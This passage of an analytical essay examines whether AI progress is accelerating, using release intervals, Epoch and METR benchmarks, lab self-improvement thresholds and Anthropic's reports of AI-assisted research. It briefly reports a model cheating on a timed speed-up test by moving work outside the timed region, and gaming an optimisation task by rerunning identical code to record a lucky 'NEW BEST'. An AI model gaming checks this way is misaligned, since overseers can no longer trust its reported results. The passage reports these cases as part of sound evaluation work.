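In mid-2026 the US government also had some influence over launches. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* (2026) said in July that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both became available on 9 July. A shared approval process could explain the timing, but so could competition between the companies.

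*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) described a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. It also noted that companies may hold models back because they lack the computing power to serve more customers, and that cynics suspected them of trying to shut out competitors or limit spending before selling shares. Safety was at least part of the reason for holding back Astra, since OpenAI reported that the model had built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

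How much vetting changed the release intervals depends on when each company submitted a model and when it got an answer. If vetting becomes routine and always takes about the same time, it will lengthen only the interval in which it begins. Restrictions on particular customers have less effect. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), but the ban did not stop Anthropic from selling its models to others.

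### How long safety testing takes

There is only scattered evidence on how the length of safety testing has changed. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card. OpenAI released it 195 to 225 days later, on 14 March 2023, and spent that time improving the model as well as testing it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, after allowing several months for earlier ones.

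That summer OpenAI twice delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Altman said the second delay was because once the weights are out "they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add safeguards after launch, so it has less need to finish every test beforehand.

The best-documented cases from 2026 suggest that developers are checking their strongest models for longer. Anthropic added a review of only 24 hours before internal use. OpenAI expanded its testing of Astra during the 27 days before launch, but has not said how long it would otherwise have tested the model. Testing probably became shorter between 2023 and 2025 and longer for some models in 2026, but the evidence is a handful of cases with different measurements.

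### What a changing wait does to the interval

Suppose a laboratory consistently finishes a model every 90 days. At first it waits 60 days before each launch, then it shortens the wait because a competitor is catching up. Later it delays one model, F, for extra safety tests.

| Model | Finished on day | Wait before launch | Launched on day | Release interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 | – |
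| B | 90 | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| C | 180 | 40 | 220 | 70 |
| D | 270 | 20 | 290 | 70 |
| E | 360 | 20 | 380 | 90 |
| F | 450 | 55 | 505 | 125 |
| G | 540 | 20 | 560 | 55 |

An outsider looking only at launch dates would think the laboratory had sped up by more than a fifth for models C and D, slowed down, and then more than doubled its speed between F and G. If the laboratory had never released F, the interval between E and G would have been 180 days.

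Averages are more reliable, because only the first and last waits affect them:

average release interval = average finishing interval + (last wait − first wait) ÷ number of intervals

In the example, this is 90 + (20 − 60) ÷ 6, or about 83 days. The formula assumes that the laboratory releases every model it finishes.

As a rough estimate, shorter waits between finishing a model and releasing it could have cut the average interval between OpenAI's major releases by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI made five major releases after GPT-4, ending with o3 764 days later, an average of one every 153 days. If the wait fell from about 210 days for GPT-4 to 30 days for o3, OpenAI was finishing a model every 189 days on average. The 30 days are an assumption, and the real effect was probably smaller, because OpenAI was still improving GPT-4 during its 210-day wait.

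The same calculation suggests that shorter waits between finishing and releasing models are an unlikely explanation for the speed-up in 2026. OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 91 days in 2025 to 68 in 2026. If it was still finishing a model every 91 days, it must have shortened its wait by 114 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI had reportedly hurried GPT-5.2, so the wait before that release was probably already much shorter than 114 days. It also delayed two models for safety reasons during 2026. Release dates are therefore more likely to understate than to exaggerate how often OpenAI finished leading models that year, though those models may have been smaller improvements.

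### Dates that would be better evidence

The date a model is first used internally matters more than its launch date for claims about AI assistance, because the model can start helping to build the next one as soon as it is in internal use. Anthropic's account of the risks of Mythos Preview described heavy internal use for programming and generating data while only certain customers had access. The model could contribute to Anthropic's research for six weeks before any partner got the preview. Dating its possible influence from the launch of Fable 5 would put the start 105 days too late.

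First internal use can come before a model is finished. Anthropic's staff first used an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas most of the tests in the system card used the final snapshot. The time from the start of work to the end of training would be a better measure of the development cycle.

Companies have given a few such dates, usually while explaining a safety decision.

| Model | Date disclosed | What had happened by then | Launch | Days between |
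|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Training had finished | 14 Mar 2023 | 195–225 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 Feb 2026 | Staff had an early version | 7 Apr 2026, partners only | 42 |
| Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | Anthropic had the model internally | None planned | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 Aug 2026 | OpenAI had tested its hacking ability | 3 Sep 2026 | 28 |

The gaps between releases can't show a trend, because each begins with a different event. The loss figures that Anthropic published in December help a little, since they include a stronger model that it had not released. Google's model cards would be a natural place to publish dates regularly.

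Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, that laboratories are best placed to track how much of their research AI is doing. They expect outsiders' estimates from indirect signals, such as release dates, to be "far less reliable". But a laboratory that is the only one to publish such figures may help its competitors or attract regulators, so they suggest a voluntary industry agreement or information-sharing arranged by government. To measure the wait before release, analysts would need to know, besides each major model's pretraining dates, when staff first used it and when the company settled on the version it launched.

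## How much capability each release adds

Premise 4 is that the pace of progress has risen, and not only the number of releases. An identity connects the two:

pace of progress = average capability gained per release × releases per year

Putting numbers into the identity requires a scale of capability, and most of the figures below use the ECI. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI data, Epoch AI draws on more than fifty benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from models tested on several of them. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The two models were released 413 days apart.

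In data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI launched the first reasoning models. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. At a constant 14 points a year, the gain per release depends only on the interval:

gain per release = 14 × interval in days ÷ 365

The chart of OpenAI and Anthropic releases that spread on X in September shows an interval of 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. At a constant rate of progress, the longer interval adds 2.8 points and the shorter one adds 0.7. Releases could therefore become four times as frequent without progress getting any faster.

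The same arithmetic applies to a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which an AI agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Globaia puts the doubling time in METR's data at 129 days. At that rate, a model released 73 days after its predecessor would have a time horizon 48 per cent longer, and one released after 18 days would have a time horizon 10 per cent longer. Four successive increases of 10 per cent compound to about the same gain as one of 48 per cent.

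### Smaller steps at an unchanged pace

In Epoch's data, thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. From o1-mini to GPT-5, there were five new records in 329 days, or one every 66 days, and each added 2.7 points on average. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, there were seven in 306 days, or one every 44 days, and each added 1.8 points on average. The interval between records and the average gain both fell by a third, so the pace barely changed, from 14.8 points a year to 14.9.

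The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, and the jumps have come faster but become smaller. Close competition alone can shorten these stays, as it can shorten Keenable's gaps.

The next table uses Epoch's scores to make a separate calculation for each company. It covers the major releases counted earlier, up to the end of Epoch's data, and assigns each interval to the year it ended.

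| Company and year | Average interval (days) | Points gained per release | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 155.5 | 4.9 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 91 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| OpenAI, 2026 to 9 July | 70 | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 106 | 5.8 | 20.1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 104 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Anthropic, 2026 to 9 June | 49 | 3.1 | 23.2 |

OpenAI's record fits the sceptical reading well. Between 2024 and 2026 its releases became more than twice as frequent, but each added about half as much capability. Its overall pace of improvement rose only a little, and all of that rise came before 2026. Anthropic's gain per release also fell, but its pace of improvement rose by about two thirds in 2026.

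Anthropic's figure for 2026, 23 points a year, depends heavily on Fable 5, which came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher. If the count stops at Opus 4.8, the pace is 15. Todd raised the possibility that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI before Mythos and then caught up, and the public scores are consistent with that. Opus 4.5 was about four points below Epoch's trend line for the whole industry when it came out, and Fable 5 was half a point above it. Without that catching up, Anthropic's pace would have been close to the industry's 14.

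The gain from a single release is too small to measure reliably. Epoch's 90 per cent range for GPT-5.4's score is 154.6 to 158.4, which overlaps with the range of 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. As releases come closer together, the gain from one to the next shrinks but the measurement error does not, so a test for acceleration has to use many releases.

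### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on 16 April, is the most careful public test of this kind. It covers four measures of capability:

- the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

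For the mathematics index, Epoch used a method from educational testing that puts easy and hard questions on one scale. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty. Epoch adapted the method for WeirdML, where a model can score points by guessing.

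Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, which means a constant pace. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a straight line that could bend at a point estimated from the data. The other five steepen steadily, from a line with a small logarithmic term, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

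A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted new data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far its forecasts missed the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether dropping single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, changed which curve came out best.

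The study also prepared the data in four ways, partly because of release cadence. The first version used only models that set a new record when they came out. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records. The fourth filled in daily values along a straight line from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases would not automatically look like faster progress.

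More frequent launches can make capability appear to rise faster even when research has not sped up. Suppose capability inside the laboratories rises steadily by 14 points a year. The best public score lags behind it because it stays flat between launches. The average lag is 1.4 points when launches are 73 days apart and about 0.3 points when they are 18 days apart. The public score therefore gains about one extra point while the industry moves from the slower cadence to the faster one. Joining the record scores with straight lines removes the flat stretches and most of this effect.

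Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch found that its main conclusions held across the four preparations, so frequent releases alone can't explain the speed-up. Across those three, the pair of straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

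Epoch offers two explanations for the exception. First, WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Second, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The exception is a problem for a claim about AI research, because writing machine-learning code is closer to a laboratory's own work than competition mathematics is. But engineers at a laboratory can give a model tools and as many attempts as it needs, so WeirdML's restrictions make it a poor match for that work too.

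The size of the acceleration depends on the method. Epoch AI had earlier found a 90 per cent speed-up in the ECI, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. That analysis used data back to December 2021, and Epoch advised caution about scores from before 2023. The later figures of 6 and 14 points a year come from sorting models by type instead of by date. The speed-up is somewhere between 1.9-fold and 2.3-fold, and both methods give about the same present pace.

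### What the acceleration leaves open

Epoch's study shows that the pace changed around 2024 but not why. Epoch uses "reasoning" as a label for several changes that happened within a few months: models began to write out their reasoning, and laboratories used more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning in post-training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's policy on severe risks, stated that OpenAI could release better models more often than ever because advances in reasoning unlocked new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". OpenAI was in a position to know why its release intervals were short, and its explanation does not involve AI assistance.

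The shape of the curve is weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI development. If each model made the next one arrive sooner or improve more, progress should keep steepening, as in the exponential and hyperbolic curves. A new training method that everyone adopts would instead produce a jump and a steeper straight line. The straight lines predicted best, but several steepening curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

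Epoch also warns that the three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers, and laboratories have deliberately worked on them. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they would share any flaw that comes from testing mainly what is easy to check.

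Later data are mixed. Epoch's September update kept the straight line through Fable 5. No model it scored between Fable 5 and mid-August beat Fable 5's 162.5 points, although the line had risen to 164.5 by then. In November, Globaia's chart of the ECI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Epoch's line, extended to that date, gives about 168, with a 90 per cent prediction range of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the range expected from a constant pace. Some of the difference may come from the scale, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, is at 122 on Globaia's chart but 126 in Epoch's September data.

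METR's evidence also points to a second acceleration, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Globaia summarises, reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR already considered time horizons above 16 hours unreliable in the spring, when the leading model had reached about 17.

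### Thresholds that measure progress per unit of time

Laboratories face the same problem when they write safety rules about AI speeding up its own development, because a rule that counted releases would depend on how they name their products. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the shortened time. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

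This wording compares equal amounts of progress, so more frequent launches alone don't trigger it. On Epoch's scores, o3 was 4.4 points above the finished o1 and 11.3 above o1-preview. Gaining 4.4 points in four weeks would be a pace of 57 points a year, and gaining 11.3 would be a pace of 147. It is unclear from OpenAI's text which gain counts as a generation.

GPT-5.2 shows why the "several months" matter. It came out exactly four weeks after GPT-5.1 and scored 3.7 points higher, a rate of 48 points a year. Measured from GPT-5, which came out 126 days before GPT-5.2 and scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1, the rate is under 10 points a year.

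*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, objects that OpenAI's threshold has no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to judge whether two steps are equivalent, and no fixed length for "several months". It also argues that the threshold would take effect too late. If "several" means six, progress at five times the old pace would produce about two and a half years' worth of advances before the threshold applied (the post rounds this up to three). The post proposes halting instead when METR's time horizon passes two months. This test doesn't depend on release dates, but it relies on a measurement that already fails at 16 hours.

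Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a definition that an outsider could calculate. They start from the thresholds of three companies. Anthropic's requires a doubled pace for a year. OpenAI's requires five times the pace for several months. Google DeepMind's speaks of progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. If "several months" means three, the first two amount to the same extra progress:

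- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress
- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

Anterola and colleagues therefore set a common minimum at five times the trend for at least three months. For each new leading model from a company, they calculate a rate of improvement:

r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the ECI scores of the earlier and the later model, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times a baseline rate and the two dates are at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If analysts kept updating it, a continuous acceleration would raise the baseline too, and they might never notice a break.

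Under the three-month minimum, a company that launches a new leader every ten weeks could never cross the threshold, because its consecutive models would always be less than three months apart. Anterola and colleagues therefore compare each model with the most recent leading model that is at least three months older. A longer span also reduces the effect of measurement error. An error of two points in the difference between two scores shifts the annual rate by 41 points if the models are 18 days apart, but by only 8 points if they are 91 days apart.

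They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from Anthropic's system card. Mythos scored 161. Opus 4.6 was 61 days older, too recent to serve as the comparison, so they used Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and was 134 days older. That gives a gain of about 44 points a year. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16 points a year, so Anthropic was progressing at 2.7 times its earlier pace, well short of five times. Using Opus 4.6 would have raised the ratio to 3.3.

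The rule gives a lower result for Fable 5 on Epoch's public scores. The comparison model is Opus 4.6, which was 124 days older and scored 7.5 points lower. That is a gain of 22 points a year, or 1.4 times the baseline set by the same two Claude models. The two results use scores from different versions of the index, so the gap between 2.7 and 1.4 shouldn't be read as a slowdown, but it does indicate how much the result can vary with the benchmarks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own, lower early-warning threshold.

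Anterola and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their rule. It is backward-looking because the gain a model represents comes before that model can help anyone do research. It uses release dates, although dates of first internal use would be better, and a company could delay a launch to stay under the threshold. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview for another three months without improving it, the ratio would have fallen from 2.7 to 1.6. The rule also assumes that AI caused the acceleration. To check this, they suggest looking for a matching break in the computing power used for training and experiments. They would keep the threshold even if the cause stayed uncertain, because faster progress raises other risks whatever its cause.

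### Small steps and quick feedback

Small capability gains add up across releases, and the identity already includes their sum. More frequent releases show acceleration only if the total gain over a given period also increases.

Frequent releases can speed up learning. Customers find faults sooner, engineers correct them before the next version, and each model can start helping with its successor earlier. Suppose each new model makes the laboratory 2 per cent faster at building the next. Five models a year would then make it about 10 per cent faster, and twenty would make it about 49 per cent faster. But this assumes that a small update helps as much as a large one. If the help is proportional to the capability added, and the twenty smaller models together add as much capability as the five larger ones, each smaller model makes the laboratory only 0.5 per cent faster, and the year's gain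 is again about 10 per cent.

The remaining benefit of more frequent releases is that improvements come into use sooner. An improvement that is ready at a random time waits on average half an interval for the next launch, which is about 36 days at the slower cadence and 9 at the faster one. The faster cadence therefore gives a one-time saving of about four weeks. The saving is even smaller for a laboratory's own researchers, who often have a model before the public does.

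If quicker feedback had a large effect, the ECI should have risen faster as releases became more frequent, but it did not between September 2024 and June 2026. This steady pace doesn't rule out a benefit, because harder research may have offset it. Even a clear benefit would not be evidence of AI assistance if it came from customers reporting faults. It would make premise 4 more likely, but it would also introduce another cause that competes with the one in premise 5.

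## What laboratories report about AI assistance in their own research

Premise 5 is that AI assistance caused the rise in the pace of progress. Launch dates can't test this, but the companies publish some figures on how much of their research work AI does, and Anthropic has published far more than the others. Its figures cover how much code AI writes, how much more each employee gets done with AI (the uplift), how fast its models improve, and how much of that improvement is due to AI. Only the last tests premise 5 directly, and it is the hardest to measure. Anthropic has motives both to exaggerate and to understate that figure. A large speed-up is good advertising for Claude, but AI that doubled the pace of progress would cross the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, at which point the policy calls for stronger security and monitoring.

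### Code, experiments and judgement

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, its programming agent. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Other software produced some of the lines not credited to Claude, so people typed less than a fifth of the merged code.

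The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. Many of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

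Faster coding speeds up only the part of the job that consists of coding. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Anthropic cites, gives the limit. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is half of an engineer's work and becomes eight times as fast, the engineer gets 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the engineer's output. An eightfold speed-up in coding would quadruple output only if coding had previously taken 86 per cent of the engineer's time. Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers merged more code and human review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude check proposed changes for bugs. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

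Claude can also run experiments. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that real training runs will become 52 times faster. In some attempts, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the calculation outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic left those attempts out of the average.

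In another project, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

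Anthropic's staff still choose which problems to work on, and Claude's judgement is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion in only about 20 per cent of cases. Because Anthropic picked the first set for the researchers' mistakes, the test is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it matches a researcher's.

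OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" but gave no figure for the time saved. Staff could not use the model until an early version existed, so it may have helped to debug its own training but can't have helped to plan it. An older model could have helped with the planning, but OpenAI's statement was about the new one. The statement shows that AI did some of the work on GPT-5.3-Codex, but not how much longer than the 49 days in Cowen's example the release would have taken without that help.

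Emberson's figures for coding-agent use at OpenAI have the same weakness, because usage is an input to research, like the number of chips. Six months of monthly doubling would multiply use by 64, but a researcher who runs 64 times as many agents doesn't make 64 times as many discoveries.

### How much more work people get done

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because research by METR shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work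 and being 50 per cent more productive.

METR had already criticised a different Anthropic survey, about the use of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that came out after the model's release, including its own tests.

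Anthropic then revised the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no issues with how the new version presented the evidence, but still recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options. The poll of 130 people addresses the sample size, but every respondent still has to imagine working without AI, which few of them had done recently. One Anthropic employee said they had last written any code themselves about five months earlier.

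An uplift of 4 can also mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three measures. "Current work acceleration" is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. "Parallel labour acceleration" is how many times more staff the company would need to do equally well without AI. "Serial labour acceleration" is how many times faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. Redwood Research considers the serial measure among the most relevant for judging how close AI is to automating AI research.

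A case from Anthropic shows how much these measures can differ. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so by the measure of current work, Claude saved four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the serial measure counts only the value to the company of having fewer errors. Anthropic tried to exclude such cases from its poll by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless.

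Redwood Research's best guess for the serial measure was about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering, and it stressed its low confidence in both. It suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. It mainly criticized Anthropic for publishing the number with almost no detail about the question or how seriously people had answered it, although the number was nearly the only direct public evidence on the matter. Anthropic has since described the method in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

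### The bend in Anthropic's capability trend

The system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April 2026 contains the company's most detailed attempt to trace an acceleration to its cause. It uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic kept only the Claude models that set a new company record and fitted one straight line to their scores before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 would mean that capability was rising twice as fast after the breakpoint.

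Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because the line after the breakpoint is fitted to very few models, so one big jump at the end can dominate it. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model as strong as Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain too. Anthropic checked how stable the ratio was by dropping groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest remaining uncertainty.

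A faster rise in capability crosses Anthropic's threshold only if AI caused it. The company uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration by AI, which can't be happening if capability isn't rising faster. Capability was rising faster, so Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

One of Anthropic's arguments was that people had made the advances behind the jump. It interviewed the researchers involved, who said that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the part it can least support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

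Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help reflected in the trend came from models earlier than Mythos Preview, whose own contribution would appear only in its successors. Redwood Research replied that this is little comfort, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. That is a fair objection to using the timing as reassurance, but it doesn't affect the claim that people made the advances.

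Anthropic staff reported an average productivity uplift of about 4x, but promising ideas still need large-scale tests that take a lot of computing power, and the chips don't run faster when employees work faster. Anthropic therefore estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than a factor of 2. In the first weeks of internal use, staff had also claimed that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had claimed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, since it followed up only on positive claims.

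Anthropic's final judgement rested less on the trend than on daily experience. Its automated tests of research skill no longer helped, because Mythos Preview had passed almost all of their thresholds. Staff didn't think the model was close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the tools around it. In one of the failures Anthropic published, the model ran about 160 more experiments while optimising a program, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky timing, and recorded one outlier as "NEW BEST".

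Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, scored close to the old trend. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chart in the August Risk Report also put Opus on the line extrapolated from earlier models and Mythos several months ahead of it. Opus was a cheaper product line, so its scores don't cancel out the jump, but they meant that only one family of models showed the bend in the trend.

### What an uplift of 4 could do to release intervals

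In the same card, Anthropic estimated that AI would need to provide an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" to double overall progress. Since the uplift was about 4, that means about 40. Anthropic published no formula, but a simple one fits. Suppose the progress multiplier is the uplift raised to a constant power a, which economists call an elasticity. Then:

40^a = 2, so a = ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.19

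4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

So an uplift of 4 would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. If everything else stayed the same, including the gain per release, the intervals between releases would shrink by the same factor. In the count used earlier for major releases, Anthropic's median interval fell from 106 days in 2024 to 69.5 in 2026. A factor of 1.3 would bring 106 days down to 82, which would explain about two thirds of the fall. ARK Invest's count shows a larger fall, from 168 days to 71.5, but the 168 is probably a mistake. The same factor would bring 168 days down to about 129 and explain 40 per cent of that fall.

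This is only an illustration, and both shares are upper bounds if Anthropic's conversion is right. ARK's median for 2026 is the midpoint of the intervals that ended with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 came out before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 came out seven weeks after they got it, so an uplift of 4 can't have applied to most of the work on either model. Much of the shortening had also happened by 2025, when staff reported an uplift of 1.5. At the same elasticity, that uplift would make progress 1.08 times as fast and cut a 106-day interval to 98 days. Each release in 2026 also added less capability than releases in 2024 did, which would shorten the intervals even without help from AI.

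Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's conversion is far too pessimistic. In its model, the speed of research on algorithms is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour is the serial uplift. Research on algorithms produces about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs produce the rest. An uplift of 4 with no extra computing power for experiments then gives:

⅔ × 4^0.55 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

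On this estimate, progress would double at an uplift of about 5.3 instead of 40. According to the post, the equivalent figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is about 8. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the formula's results across that range.

| Conversion | Progress at an uplift of 1.5 | Progress at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double progress |
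|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, as a constant elasticity of 0.19 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 40 |
| Redwood Research's formula, exponent 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| Redwood Research's formula, exponent 0.55 | 1.17 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| Redwood Research's formula, exponent 0.7 | 1.22 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

The exponent depends on how much experiments, rather than people's time, limit research. If a laboratory's researchers mostly wait for chips, the exponent is low and even a large uplift speeds up progress only a little. With an exponent of 0.7, staff who really worked four times as fast would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold in March. The survey result therefore doesn't establish whether progress had doubled, even if every respondent was right.

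Yet the two organisations' estimates of the overall speedup in spring 2026 are close. Anthropic combined a high uplift with a low elasticity and arrived at about 1.3. Redwood Research thought the uplift was much lower, and its formula converts an uplift of 1.55 into a speedup of 1.18. Both estimates imply that AI was speeding up progress by roughly a fifth to a third. Redwood Research also allowed that Anthropic may have meant something looser, that doubling progress would need a survey answer of 40 because such answers mostly capture people's impressions. In that case, the two may not really disagree about the conversion.

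### How Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026

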